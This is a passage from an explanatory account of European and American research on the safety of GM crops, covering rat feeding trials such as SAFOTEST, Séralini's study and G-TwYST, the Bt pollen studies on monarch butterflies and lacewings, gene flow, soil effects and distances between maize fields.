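The Royal Society had said that only better-designed experiments could settle the question. The EU soon funded some through the SAFOTEST project, which ran from February 2000 to July 2004. Ib Knudsen of the Danish food authority led the project, and Kuiper's institute was a partner. The team developed three kinds of GM rice: one with Pusztai's snowdrop lectin, one with the kidney bean lectin, which is poisonous to mammals, and one with a Bt toxin. They analysed each rice chemically, tested the new proteins on cells, ran a 28-day animal study to adjust the diet and then fed the rice to rats for 90 days.

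*A 90-day safety study in Wistar rats fed genetically modified rice* (Poulsen, Kroghsbo and colleagues, 2007) describes the trial with snowdrop lectin. Male and female rats ate a diet that was 60 per cent rice, either GM or from the parent variety. Those on GM rice consumed about 60 milligrams of lectin per kilogram of body weight a day. They differed significantly from the others on several measures, but the scientists considered none of the differences harmful. They nevertheless wrote that the design "did not enable us to conclude on the safety of the GM food". Pusztai's much-criticised experiment had included a group fed the unmodified food with added lectin. This trial had no such group, so the scientists could not tell whether the lectin or some other change in the rice had caused the differences.

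*Safety testing of GM-rice expressing PHA-E lectin* (Poulsen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial in which female rats ate parent rice, GM rice, or GM rice spiked with extra kidney bean lectin. The GM rice gave them about 30 milligrams of the lectin per kilogram of body weight a day and the spiked rice about 70, and the scientists could detect the poison's effects. The spiked rice was a positive control, a test on something known to be harmful. Without one, nobody can tell whether a null result means that the food is safe or that the method is too weak. In the Commission's 2010 volume, the SAFOTEST team concluded from this trial that a well-designed 90-day study was sensitive enough to assess GM food. That conclusion goes rather far, because the trial showed that the method can detect a known gut poison at a high dose, and a mild or slow effect would be harder to find.

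The Bt rice gave the rats much less of the new protein, 0.54 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. *A 90-day safety study of genetically modified rice expressing Cry1Ab protein* (2007) reported no harm to the rats' behaviour or weight gain.

All three papers appeared almost three years after the EU had resumed approvals. Pusztai's main suspicion was that the process of genetic modification had itself affected the rats, and none of the papers tested this directly in potatoes.

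Two other EU projects dealt with how to assess GM food. ENTRANSFOOD brought together scientists from public institutes and industry, who published a testing strategy in 2004. They recommended comparing the GM plant with its conventional counterpart, measuring individual nutrients and toxins, and using the differences to decide what to test further. Kuiper was the first editor of the results. The group also agreed that rigorous risk assessment would not be enough to win public support, because people also cared about benefits, sustainability and effects on society. The later project, GMSAFOOD, looked for biomarkers (measurable signs in the body) that could reveal effects on animals or people after a GM food went on sale.

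### Séralini's two-year study

In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a biologist at the University of Caen in France, published a rat study of NK603, a Monsanto maize that tolerates the weedkiller Roundup, in the journal *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. Monsanto had tested the maize on rats for 90 days. Séralini's group reanalysed the company's data and saw what they took to be the first signs of liver and kidney damage, so they extended the test to two years.

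*Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment* describes the team's experiment on 200 rats, divided into ten groups of ten males and ten females. Three groups ate the maize at 11, 22 or 33 per cent of their diet, three ate the same amounts of maize treated with Roundup, and three drank water containing Roundup. That left one control group for all nine comparisons. The team reported more liver and kidney disease in treated males and many mammary tumours in treated females.

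Toxicologists objected mainly to the number of rats and the strain. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) guideline for cancer studies requires at least 50 animals of each sex per group. In the *Republished study*, the team replied that they had not designed a cancer study, because earlier research had shown signs of liver and kidney trouble but given no reason to expect tumours. This justifies their design, but the tumour counts are still weak evidence because the groups were small. Sprague-Dawley rats, the strain used, also develop many mammary tumours without treatment.

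The journal's editor retracted the paper in November 2013 because he considered its results inconclusive, though he had found no fraud. Séralini's group protested that inconclusive results are not normally a reason for retraction, and another journal, *Environmental Sciences Europe*, republished the study in June 2014.

### The publicly funded trials that followed

Two EU projects and one French one then fed GM maize to rats on a larger scale. The first EU project, GRACE, aimed to find out how useful feeding trials are for assessing GM crops. It was already growing its maize in Catalonia during the 2012 season, before Séralini's study could have prompted it, although people often describe all three projects as responses to him. The Commission funded the other, G-TwYST, which began in April 2014, partly to address concerns about his study. *Facilitating a transparent and tailored scientific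 discussion* announced that G-TwYST would also include a two-year cancer study of the insect-resistant maize MON 810, but all three trials the project carried out used NK603.

The table gives the group sizes for GRACE from *Variability of control data and relevance of observed group differences* and for G-TwYST from *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019). The last column applies the formula above to individual rats.

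| Trial | Maize | Length | Rats per sex and group | Smallest detectable difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, studies A and B | MON 810 | 90 days | 16 | 1.0 |
| GRACE, studies D and E | MON 810 | 90 days | 10 | 1.25 |
| GRACE, study C | MON 810 | 1 year | 20 | 0.9 |
| G-TwYST, two trials | NK603 | 90 days | 16 | 1.0 |
| G-TwYST, cancer study | NK603 | 2 years | 50 | 0.6 |

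In *Ninety-day oral toxicity studies on two genetically modified maize MON810 varieties*, Zeljenková, Ambrušová and colleagues (2014) assumed that a difference of less than one standard deviation was unlikely to matter for health. On that basis, they calculated that they needed 17 rats per group, then rounded down to 16 because they housed the rats in pairs.

Housing the rats in pairs weakens the trial somewhat. Two rats in one cage share food and surroundings, so the scientists averaged each pair's results, which left eight cages to compare. Eight cages provide as much information as 16 separately housed rats only if cagemates are no more alike than other rats.

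A feeding trial can miss a large difference between groups. In study A, males fed a diet containing 33 per cent GM maize had on average 15 per cent more white blood cells than the control males. The difference was not significant, because the count varied so much between cages that the trial could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 30 per cent or more.

Other differences in study A were significant. These males differed significantly from the controls on 13 of 43 measures of blood and organ weight, when chance alone should have produced about two such differences. They had higher blood sugar and cholesterol and a lighter pancreas, for example. Males on each of two other conventional maize varieties differed from the controls on only one measure. Some of the 13 differences are connected, like those in sodium and chloride, so they are not 13 independent findings, but they are still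 hard to dismiss as chance.

Zeljenková and colleagues concluded that the differences did not matter for health. Most values were within or near the range for rats fed conventional maize or the breeder's range for healthy rats. The females did not show the same changes, and microscopic examination found no related damage. Their best argument comes from study B, which used a different MON 810 variety. Only one difference, a higher phosphorus level in males on 11 per cent GM maize, occurred in both studies. If the inserted gene had caused the differences, they should have appeared in both. This does not explain what caused the differences in study A, and the German group Testbiotech criticised the interpretation. Steinberg (2014) answered its objections point by point in *Response to a report and press release by Bauer-Panskus and Then*. Zeljenková, Aláčová and colleagues (2016) again reported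 no harmful effects after a longer trial, in *One-year oral toxicity study on a genetically modified maize MON810 variety*.

The G-TwYST cancer study came closest to repeating Séralini's. For two years, one group of rats ate ordinary maize and four ate NK603, which made up 11 or 33 per cent of their diet and was grown with or without Roundup. Each group had 50 males and 50 females, plus 20 of each sex that the scientists killed after one year. The scientists used Wistar rats, which develop fewer spontaneous tumours in most organs than Sprague-Dawley rats. The team found no significant increase in tumours, including mammary tumours, and no harm that they attributed to the maize.

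One difference was worrying. Significantly more males died in the group that ate 33 per cent Roundup-treated maize than among the controls, and 17 of them died of pituitary tumours, compared with 12 controls. Steinberg and colleagues point out that such tumours were about equally common in the two groups, at 58 and 62 per cent. The males on this diet had also gained a lot of weight in the second year, and heavy rats tend to develop these tumours earlier. That explanation is plausible, but the team proposed it after seeing the data, and it doesn't explain why these males gained more weight. The difference could also be due to chance. With four GM diets and two sexes there were eight comparisons, and the probability of at least one false alarm at the 5 per cent level is about one in three. Females on the same diet died less often than the controls, though not significantly.

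Even a trial with 50 rats per group could miss considerable harm. Among the control females, 44 per cent had mammary tumours. With groups of 50, the share would have to rise to about 71 per cent to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, and with Séralini's groups of ten, to about 93 per cent. The G-TwYST result is therefore good evidence against a large increase in tumours, but not against a modest one.

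For the measurements taken after three and six months, the scientists also added an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is small enough to fall within the normal variation between conventional maize diets. A sloppy experiment with few animals is likely to find "no difference" in an ordinary test but usually fails an equivalence test, so passing the equivalence test is stronger evidence. The scientists had no comparable data on normal variation for the second year and relied on expert judgement instead.

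The project was unusually open. Seventy people from 19 countries commented on the plans or results, and the raw data are public. But the pathologist who examined the tissues knew which rats had eaten which diet, which the Royal Society had criticised in Pusztai's case. Steinberg and colleagues defended this as normal practice in toxicology, arguing that knowing the groups helps a pathologist notice subtle damage.

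The French project, GMO90+, fed rats both MON 810 and NK603 for six months. Its scientists also reported no biologically meaningful effects.

### The compulsory 90-day test

While these trials were still running, the EU made the 90-day feeding study compulsory. Implementing Regulation 503/2013, which took effect in December 2013, requires a company that wants to sell food or feed from a new GM crop to carry out such a study for each genetic modification. GRACE published its first results ten months later, so they cannot have been the reason for the rule.

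The evidence has not led the EU to drop its requirement for 90-day feeding studies. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses GM crops for the EU, considers animal studies unnecessary when the plant's genetics and composition show no sign of a problem. It took this view in its 2023 *Assessment of genetically modified maize MON 87419 for food and feed uses* and its 2024 *Assessment of genetically modified maize MON 94804*. Monsanto's successor, Bayer, still had to supply a 90-day study for each crop because the regulation required it. Both studies used 16 rats per sex and group, housed in pairs, as GRACE had done in studies A and B.

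## Laboratory and field studies of butterflies and other insects

Scientists control how much of a GM crop each rat eats in a feeding trial, but they cannot control what wild insects eat. Research on non-target organisms, the species that a pest-killing crop is not meant to harm, therefore has to establish both how much of the toxin harms an insect and how often the insect encounters that much in the field. The best-known dispute in this research, over the monarch butterfly, began with an experiment that tested only toxicity.

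### Losey's caterpillars

The monarch butterfly winters in Mexico and breeds across the United States and southern Canada. Its caterpillars eat only milkweed, which often grows in and around maize fields, where maize pollen blows onto the milkweed leaves. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* points out that Bt toxin is meant to kill moth caterpillars, so scientists could expect it to harm butterfly caterpillars too. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates Bt crops as pesticides, registered the first Bt maize in 1995 without requiring tests on monarchs. According to Prospect's *The butterfly flap* (2003), the agency did not think monarchs were likely to be present around maize fields.

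John Losey, an entomologist at Cornell University, and two colleagues ran a test that had not yet been done, feeding caterpillars milkweed leaves dusted with Bt maize pollen. They misted the leaves with water and tapped on pollen until the coating looked like that on leaves from a maize field. Some leaves got pollen from Bt11 maize, some from an unrelated conventional hybrid, and some got none. Each treatment had five leaves, with five three-day-old caterpillars on each leaf.

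After four days, 44 per cent of the caterpillars on Bt pollen had died, and none of the others had. The survivors weighed 0.16 grams on average, compared with 0.38 grams for caterpillars on clean leaves. Ordinary pollen also made the caterpillars eat somewhat less, but those on Bt pollen ate only about half as much as those on ordinary pollen.

*Nature* published the result in May 1999. It was good evidence that Bt pollen could kill monarchs, but little evidence of how many it killed outdoors. Losey's team had estimated the amount of pollen by eye instead of counting grains, and the caterpillars had nothing else to eat. In a statement carried by SeedQuest, Losey warned that "it would be inappropriate to draw any conclusions" about field populations from these results alone. The paper also referred to potentially "profound implications for the conservation of monarch butterflies". Newspapers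 emphasized those implications, and the *New York Times* called the monarch the "Bambi of the insect world".

Laura Jesse and John Obrycki of Iowa State University had already finished a more realistic experiment, though it took another year to appear, as *Field deposition of Bt transgenic corn pollen* (Jesse and Obrycki, 2000). They stood potted milkweed in maize fields while the crop was shedding pollen, so that the wind determined how much landed on the leaves, then fed the leaves to caterpillars indoors. About 20 per cent of the caterpillars on leaves with Bt pollen died within 48 hours, compared with 3 per cent on leaves without pollen. The caterpillars still had no choice of food, and no rain washed the leaves once they were in the laboratory.

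The European Commission reacted to Losey's paper by freezing the approval process for Bt maize, according to *Butterflies and Bt corn*, a brochure from the US Department of Agriculture's Agricultural Research Service. The freeze changed little because approvals had already stopped. Austria went further and banned MON 810 in June 1999, citing harm to non-target insects as one of its reasons.

### Who paid for the answer

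The first field studies took place in the summer of 1999, and industry paid about 60 per cent of their cost. Scientists presented the results at a meeting in Chicago that November. Industry publicists had telephoned newspapers the day before, and several papers reported that the meeting would find little risk. None of the studies found deaths on the scale that Losey had, but several scientists at the meeting were still worried, mainly about a type of maize called event 176. An "event" is a single successful insertion of DNA and all the plants descended from it.

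A broader group controlled the next round of studies. The Agricultural Research Service's *Q&A* records that the service and a consortium of biotechnology companies each put $100,000 into a common fund in December 1999. Five people chose the grants: an official from the service, two university scientists, Eric Sachs of Monsanto, and Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that had used Losey's findings to attack the EPA. Environment Canada paid for similar work in Ontario. About 40 scientists from government, universities, industry and environmental groups had agreed on the questions at a workshop in February 2000, and they standardised their methods so they could pool their data.

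Separate teams measured how toxic the pollen was, how much of it landed on milkweed, whether caterpillars were present at the same time as the pollen, and how well caterpillars survived in real fields. They submitted their papers together, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* printed six of them on 9 October 2001. BioCentury's *EPA pushes out Monarch results* (2001) reported that the journal had released them in September at the EPA's request.

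Two results were unexpected. Many monarchs laid their eggs on milkweed inside maize fields, where pollen was thickest, and not at the edges as the scientists had thought, so the assumption behind the 1995 registration was wrong. The teams also found that pollen samples often contained ground-up anthers, the pollen-making parts of the flower, which release much more toxin than pollen does. When the scientists sieved the anthers out, the harm to caterpillars disappeared. Anther fragments may explain some of the deaths in earlier laboratory tests, including Losey's.

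### The risk calculation

Sears, Hellmich and colleagues (2001), in *Impact of Bt corn pollen on monarch butterfly populations*, combined the measurements. In outline, the share of monarchs harmed is a product of four shares:

share harmed = (caterpillars living in or near maize) × (those present while maize sheds pollen) × (maize that is Bt) × (exposed caterpillars that receive a toxic dose)

The table gives the main numbers from the research, as the Agricultural Research Service and Sears and colleagues report them.

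| Factor | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Living in or near maize | Only part of the population; milkweed was generally denser outside farmland |
| Overlap of young caterpillars with pollen shed | Ontario 62%, Minnesota and Wisconsin 40%, Maryland 20%, Iowa 15% |
| Bt share of North American maize | 19% |
| Pollen grains per cm² of milkweed leaf | 171 inside the field, 63 at its edge, 14 two metres away; 95% of leaf samples below 600 |
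| Harmful dose for Bt11, MON 810 and TC1507 | More than 1,000 grains per cm² |
| Harmful dose for event 176 | About 10 grains per cm² |

These figures give a rough upper limit on the share of caterpillars harmed by the three common types. If every caterpillar lived inside a maize field and any dose above 600 grains were toxic, the share would be 0.62 × 0.19 × 0.05, or about 0.6 per cent, in Ontario and about 0.14 per cent in Iowa. The real share should be lower, because many monarchs breed elsewhere and the harmful dose was higher than 600 grains. Sears and colleagues called the impact negligible.

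The weakest part of this reasoning is its reliance on averages. One rainfall removed 86 per cent of the pollen from milkweed leaves, so in a dry July heavy doses would be more common across a whole region. The Bt share could also grow. The EPA required farmers in the main maize belt to plant at least 20 per cent conventional maize as a refuge for susceptible pests. If all the rest were Bt maize, the upper limit for Ontario would rise to 2.5 per cent.

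The risk to monarchs depended on the type of Bt maize, and the same calculation gives a higher risk for event 176. Its developers had added a promoter that made the plant produce extra toxin in its pollen. Wolt, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *A Screening Level Approach for Nontarget Insect Risk Assessment*, put the concentration at about twenty times that of MON 810 or Bt11. The average leaf inside a maize field carried seventeen times the dose that harmed caterpillars. Zangerl, McKenna and colleagues (2001), in *Effects of exposure to event 176 Bacillus thuringiensis corn pollen*, concluded that this maize could also have sublethal effects on another butterfly, the black swallowtail, in the field. Monarchs as a species escaped serious harm because farmers had never planted event 176 on more than 2 per cent of the maize area.

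Event 176 is the Bt-176 maize that Austria and Luxembourg had banned in 1997, before anyone had published tests of its pollen on monarchs.

### What regulators did with the result

On 16 October 2001, a week after the six papers appeared in print, the EPA renewed the registrations of Bt maize for seven years. It announced in *Biotechnology Corn Approved for Continued Use* (2001) that Bt maize did not affect monarch populations. *Are Bt crops safe?* (Mendelsohn, Kough and colleagues, 2003) records that the registrations for event 176 had run out in April and June, during the review. The research removed a product that was already disappearing, since newer types had displaced event 176 on most farms.

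As conditions of the renewal, the EPA required ecological field studies on non-target insects and measurements of the toxin in soil. It had required no such field studies when it registered the first Bt maize. Because the monarch studies had covered only short exposures, the EPA gave companies until 31 January 2003 to supply evidence on longer ones (*Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants Biopesticides Registration Action Document*, 2001). The Xerces Society, a conservation group, had asked for more, arguing in its *Comments on Docket OPP-00678B* (2001) that the monarch affair showed the agency had yet to build a strong programme for judging the risks of these crops.

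The longer studies did find harm. Dively, Rose and colleagues (2004), in *Effects on Monarch Butterfly Larvae*, kept caterpillars on milkweed naturally dusted with pollen from genetically modified maize for as long as the maize was shedding it. Compared with caterpillars exposed to ordinary pollen, 23.7 per cent fewer reached adulthood, and the survivors took 1.8 days longer to develop and weighed 5.5 per cent less. Daily exposure was between 122 and 188 grains per square centimetre, well within the range that had appeared harmless in tests of up to five days.

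The 2001 calculation had therefore underestimated the toxicity of ordinary Bt maize, but its conclusion still held because few monarchs would be exposed for that long. Dively and colleagues estimate roughly 0.6 per cent additional mortality in the Corn Belt, the main maize region, based on a 23.7 per cent loss among the approximately 2.4 per cent of the population exposed. Even without this exposure, fewer than one monarch caterpillar in ten reaches adulthood.

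The Agricultural Research Service also argued that Bt maize should be compared with the insecticides it replaces. In one field experiment, a common insecticide for sweet corn harmed monarchs. This argument is strong for sweet corn, which farmers spray often, but weaker for ordinary maize, because many farmers had accepted the damage from the corn borer instead of spraying.

The result had no comparable effect in Europe. The six papers came out on the day of the Commission's first Round Table, and later that month governments still refused to resume approvals. Austria kept its ban on MON 810, and in 2005 EU ministers voted to let it stand.

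### Lacewings and the EU's insect projects

Europe had its own dispute over green lacewings, which farmers value because their larvae eat aphids and small caterpillars. In 1998 Angelika Hilbeck and colleagues in Switzerland reported that 62 per cent of lacewing larvae died before adulthood when they ate caterpillars reared on Bt maize, compared with 37 per cent of those that ate other caterpillars. According to Prospect, companies had persuaded the EPA that lacewings would be immune to Bt toxins.

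The lacewing larvae may have died because the toxin passed through their prey and poisoned them, or because the prey were sick and therefore poor food. To find out which, Hilbeck's group put the toxin directly into an artificial diet, and again more larvae died. Jörg Romeis and colleagues, also in Switzerland, fed lacewing larvae the toxin in sugar solution and in 2004 reported no direct effect. They attributed the earlier deaths to sick prey. Their explanation also fits other experiments, in which lacewings were unharmed after eating healthy spider mites that contained a lot of toxin. In maize fields, lacewings eat mainly aphids, which take up almost none of the toxin, so the laboratory deaths are probably a poor guide to what happens there.

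The EU also funded research on this subject. The European Commission lists BT-BIONOTA among its projects on environmental effects, with a remit covering pollinators, plant-eating insects and their natural enemies, including predators such as lacewings. This was a wider range than the American consortium studied. A second project, PROBENBT, studied the pests themselves and how to stop them from becoming resistant to Bt toxins, so it could not help governments decide whether Bt maize harmed butterflies. Resistance is partly a commercial problem, since the seed loses its value if corn borers become resistant. The EPA was also concerned about the environment, because if Bt stopped working, farmers might return to more toxic pesticides and organic growers would lose a spray they relied on.

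### Exposure models for European butterflies

The American numbers do not apply directly to Europe, which has hundreds of butterfly and moth species with different food plants and seasons. For most of these species, nobody knows how much toxin is harmful. Wolt and colleagues, two of whom worked for the seed company Dow AgroSciences, proposed a way to screen for risk without testing every species. They took published results for eleven moth species, whose sensitivity varied more than a thousandfold, and assumed that an untested species was about as vulnerable as the most sensitive tenth. Even for event 176, they calculated a negligible risk of death more than a metre from the field. However, most of the eleven species were crop pests, and rare butterflies may differ from them in sensitivity.

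*A mathematical model of exposure of non-target Lepidoptera to Bt-maize pollen* (Perry and colleagues, 2010) describes the main European model. It combines a laboratory curve linking dose to deaths with a curve linking the amount of pollen on leaves to distance from the field. Perry and colleagues applied the model to the red admiral, the peacock butterfly and the diamondback moth in eleven maize-growing areas. In the worst case, they estimated that MON 810 would kill fewer than one in 1,572 butterfly caterpillars and fewer than one in 392 moth caterpillars.

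Critics challenged both curves. The modellers had to use laboratory data for event 176 in place of data for MON 810, so they divided the toxicity by 31, an average of published ratios that ranged from 12 to 79. Lang and colleagues disputed that figure. The modellers replied in *The usefulness of a mathematical model of exposure for environmental risk assessment* that the ratio mattered much less than the slope of the dose curve. That means the estimates depend heavily on the slope, which is also hard to measure.

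A different objection to the distance curve came from measurements on five European host plants. *Accumulation and variability of maize pollen deposition on leaves* reports that pollen deposits on these plants were considerably heavier and more uneven than earlier work had assumed. A young caterpillar eats only a small part of one leaf, so an average over many leaves describes its dose poorly. In *Response to Kruse-Plass et al. (2017)*, the modellers rejected a later critique along these lines, saying it rested on misunderstandings of general points about the risk assessment.

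EFSA has used these models since 2009. *EFSA is working to advance the environmental risk assessment* describes how the modellers extended them in 2012 to cover species with very different sensitivities. On that basis, EFSA advised keeping MON 810 at least 20 metres from protected habitats where susceptible butterflies may live. In its *Assessment of the 2023 post-market environmental monitoring report*, EFSA explains that only species with very high or extreme sensitivity would be at risk and that scientists have identified none, mainly because they have tested few species other than pests. This is weak evidence that none exist, and EFSA treats it as such. In its *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post-market environmental monitoring report*, it calls the risk "largely hypothetical" but keeps the 20-metre advice. The company's report for that year had no information on whether anyone follows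 it.

### The monarch's decline and the loss of milkweed

Monarch numbers have fallen since the 1990s. Scientists estimate the eastern population from the area of Mexican forest that the butterflies cover in winter. That area was about 18 hectares in 1996–97 and 1.79 hectares in 2024–25, which was roughly double the previous winter's area.

Pollen is an unlikely cause of the monarchs' decline, given how few caterpillars received a harmful dose. Many researchers instead suspected herbicide-tolerant GM crops, which allowed farmers to spray glyphosate over whole fields in summer. Milkweed used to survive in maize and soybean fields because ploughing and older weedkillers often left its roots alive, but glyphosate kills the roots too. This loss mattered because monarchs bred inside maize fields, as the consortium had found. The Agricultural Research Service's brochure named weedkillers that destroy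 milkweed as a threat to monarchs, but the consortium had set out to study pollen and did not measure this threat.

John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser, who had both worked on the 2001 papers, estimated in 2013 that the American Midwest had lost 58 per cent of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010, and that the number of monarchs it produced had fallen by 81 per cent. The fall in monarchs was larger because they lay almost four times as many eggs on a milkweed plant in a field as on one elsewhere.

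Monarchs declined as glyphosate use spread, but many other things changed in the same years. Inamine and colleagues argued in 2016 that summer counts had not fallen as winter counts had, so the losses probably occurred during the autumn migration. In 2021 Zylstra and colleagues analysed more than 18,000 surveys and found that, between 2004 and 2018, weather in the breeding season explained far more of the variation in summer numbers than herbicide use did. They had too little data to determine what caused the steepest decline, between 1994 and 2003, when glyphosate use was spreading. Milkweed loss could therefore still have been a major cause of the original decline, with weather driving the fluctuations since.

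The US Fish and Wildlife Service took a similarly broad view in December 2024, when it proposed listing the monarch as a threatened species. It named herbicides among the causes of habitat loss, alongside the conversion of grassland to farmland, insecticides and climate change. It missed its December 2025 deadline for a final decision. Few researchers now doubt that herbicide-tolerant crops removed a lot of milkweed, but researchers still disagree about how much of the monarch's decline this explains.

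## Field measurements and models of gene flow and soil effects

A GM crop's genes can spread, and its roots and stubble stay in the soil after harvest. EU-funded scientists therefore studied whether crop genes reach wild relatives and neighbouring fields, whether bacteria in soil or the gut pick them up, and whether GM crops affect soil organisms. The main projects on bacteria and soil began during the moratorium. The two largest projects on neighbouring fields and supply chains, SIGMEA and Co-Extra, began in May 2004 and April 2005, as approvals were resuming.

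### Wild lettuce and chicory

Scientists can measure gene flow, the movement of genes from a crop to other crops or wild relatives, without using a GM crop. They plant a variety with an inherited marker, such as an unusual colour, collect seed from unmarked plants at measured distances and count the offspring that have the marker. This shows how far pollen can travel and still fertilise a plant, but not whether the hybrids will survive and spread.

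The ANGEL project studied gene flow in two salad crops, chicory and lettuce. Chicory needs pollen from another plant, while lettuce mostly fertilises itself. The European Commission reports in its 2010 volume that crossing in chicory was most frequent within the first 20 metres and fell below 1 per cent at 60 to 90 metres. In wild chicory, some pollen travelled about 100 metres, the longest distance tested, so it may well go farther. Crossing rates in lettuce were usually 5 per cent or less, but some results in one year were much higher.

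Hybrids between cultivated and wild chicory survived at least as well as wild plants in some conditions and could go on breeding. Lettuce hybrids also survived well but lost vigour over the generations. The team put its survival figures into a population model and found that hybrids could displace wild lettuce in some environments. It found few signs that this was happening, but such signs are hard to detect because DNA found in both cultivated and wild lettuce may come from their common ancestors.

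A gene from GM chicory would therefore probably reach wild chicory nearby. The consequences would depend on the gene, since one that protected the plant from insects might spread more easily than one that changed its taste. ANGEL could not determine the consequences for any particular GM trait. Maize, the crop governments argued about most, has no wild relatives in Europe.

### Transfer to bacteria

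Some bacteria can absorb loose DNA and add it to their own. This worried regulators because some GM plants contain antibiotic resistance genes, which developers use to pick out the cells they have modified.

The GMOBILITY project, which ran from March 2000 to February 2003, looked for such transfers in food and the gut. Researchers gave bacteria a damaged copy of an antibiotic-resistance gene that GM potatoes contain intact. A bacterium that absorbed the intact gene could repair its own copy and survive the antibiotic, so the test would detect even rare transfers. The test deliberately exaggerates the risk, because bacteria take up DNA far more easily when it matches DNA they already have.

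*Bacillus subtilis*, one of the test species, never acquired the gene from GM potato DNA, even in the best laboratory conditions. For *Streptococcus gordonii*, which lives in the mouth, the team expected about three transfers per billion bacteria from raw potato and far fewer from processed potato. Most bacteria have no matching DNA, so the team multiplied the rate by 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, a factor measured in a third species. This lowered the estimate for raw potato to four or five transfers per billion billion bacteria. The estimate's accuracy depends on the borrowed factor, but the team also found no transfer to *S. gordonii* in its rumen and colon tests.

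TRANSBAC (2002–2005) did similar work on soil. Its scientists put the new genes into the plants' chloroplasts, the parts of the cell that carry out photosynthesis. Chloroplast DNA resembles bacterial DNA and each cell has many copies, so this too made transfer to bacteria more likely. About 98 per cent of the inserted DNA broke down before it reached the soil, but traces remained in the soil four years later. Bacteria acquired the genes in three of five plants, but only when scientists had added matching DNA to the bacteria.

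The laboratory tests could detect transfer rates as low as about one in 100 million. A gram of soil can contain more than 100 million bacteria, so the null result does not rule out rare transfers. The TRANSBAC team acknowledged that negative results are hard to confirm.

Rare transfers matter mainly if the gene gives the bacterium an advantage. The resistance genes in these experiments were already fairly common in soil, so a few more copies would change little. A gene for resistance to an important hospital drug would be more serious. The ENTRANSFOOD network therefore classified resistance genes by how widespread they already were and how much doctors needed the antibiotic, to help the EU decide which genes to phase out under its new directive on GMOs.

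### Soil life under Bt maize

ECOGEN (2002–2006) tested whether Bt maize harms soil organisms. In the laboratory, scientists exposed single species, including mites, springtails, worms and snails, to the Bt toxin or to Bt maize. In greenhouses, they studied small communities of organisms in pots of soil. They also sampled fields in Denmark and in northern and southern France over four years, counting organisms from microbes to earthworms.

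The laboratory tests found no harm from the toxin, although insecticides used at the field sites did affect soil invertebrates. In the greenhouse, microbe and roundworm communities differed between maize varieties, but these differences did not depend on whether the variety was Bt. In the fields, any differences linked to Bt maize were no greater than those caused by season, soil type, ploughing or choice of variety.

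This result rules out only large effects, like the null results of the feeding trials, because ploughing and season change soil life a great deal. The greenhouse and field results did not match the laboratory results well, so the team recommended testing at all three levels. The team did see changes in springtails and earthworms in herbicide-tolerant maize, and attributed them to the weedkiller.

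ECOGEN's economists also considered whether Europe had been right to wait. They could not put a price on unknown permanent harm, so they calculated how much of it people should be willing to accept in return for the benefits of Bt maize. They estimated that postponing the crop's full introduction cost EU maize growers about €150 million a year. Given the soil results, they thought the benefits probably outweighed any permanent harm and that further delay was not justified. Yet they called waiting for labelling, tracing and coexistence rules "a wise decision", though an expensive one. The two judgements are compatible if the new rules removed the main reason for waiting.

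### How far apart maize fields need to be

SIGMEA collected more than 100 sets of measurements from across Europe. About two thirds concerned oilseed rape and its relatives, and less than a sixth concerned maize. SIGMEA's *Sustainable Introduction of GM Crops into European Agriculture* (2007) reports that maize cross-pollination fell a thousandfold over the first 100 metres, to below 0.1 per cent in most cases.

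What a farmer needs to know is whether the harvest will require a GM label. EU law requires one if approved GM material makes up more than 0.9 per cent of a product, while accidental or unavoidable traces below that level need none. Czarnak-Kłos and Rodríguez-Cerezo (2010), in *Best Practice Documents for coexistence of genetically modified crops*, give these averages from a review by Sanvido and colleagues:

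| Distance from the pollen source | Average cross-pollination |
|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 5.72% |
| 10–25 m | 0.35% |
| 25–50 m | 0.23% |
| More than 50 m | 0.19% |

Harvesting mixes the grain, so the average over the whole field counts. If a conventional field lies right beside a GM field and extends 100 metres away from it, the average is

(10 × 5.72 + 15 × 0.35 + 25 × 0.23 + 50 × 0.19) / 100 = 0.78 per cent

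This harvest would need no label, even without a gap between the fields. The harvest from a field only 50 metres deep would average 1.36 per cent and need a label. If the farmer with the deeper field harvested the first 10 metres separately, the rest would average only 0.23 per cent.

These figures are rough because the experiments measured cross-pollination in different ways. Averages also do not show the worst cases, and a rule has to protect the farmers affected by those too. Allnutt and colleagues fitted a curve to more than 55 British trials and calculated the distance needed to protect a quarter-hectare field with 98 per cent confidence. The distance was 19 metres for a limit of 0.9 per cent, 41 metres for 0.5 per cent and 251 metres for 0.1 per cent.

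Seed and shared machinery can also add GM material to a conventional harvest. If the seed already contains 0.5 per cent and machinery adds 0.1 per cent, pollen can add only 0.3 per cent before the harvest needs a label. Czarnak-Kłos and Rodríguez-Cerezo therefore list distances between fields for several limits on GM content from pollen. They assume that the conventional field is downwind and flowers at the same time as the GM field.

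| Limit on GM content from pollen | Maize for grain | Maize for silage (whole plant) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 15–50 m | 0–25 m |
| 0.5% | 35–60 m | 15–40 m |
| 0.3% | 70–100 m | 30–55 m |
| 0.1% | 105 m to 250–500 m | 85–120 m |

The distances for silage are shorter because foreign pollen affects only the grain, which is at most about half of the harvested plant. The assumption that seed has 0.5 per cent GM content is pessimistic, because in 2006 inspectors in the member states found approved GMOs in only 1.9 per cent of the conventional maize seed lots they tested, mostly at levels below 0.5 per cent.

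Most field trials have a single source of pollen, but a farming region may have dozens. SIGMEA's scientists therefore built a computer model that combines a map of the fields with weather, varieties and farming practices to estimate the GM content of each conventional field. They simulated a landscape in Alsace with maize on 70 per cent of the arable land and GM varieties on a tenth of the maize area. Conventional fields averaged 0.23 per cent GM content when the GM fields were scattered and 0.18 per cent when they were closer together.

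Individual fields can exceed such averages. In Spain, SIGMEA found some conventional fields above 0.9 per cent where they were completely surrounded by GM maize that flowered at the same time. No practical distance guarantees zero cross-pollination, since the rate was typically still 0.01 per cent between 100 metres and several kilometres.

### Oilseed rape and beet

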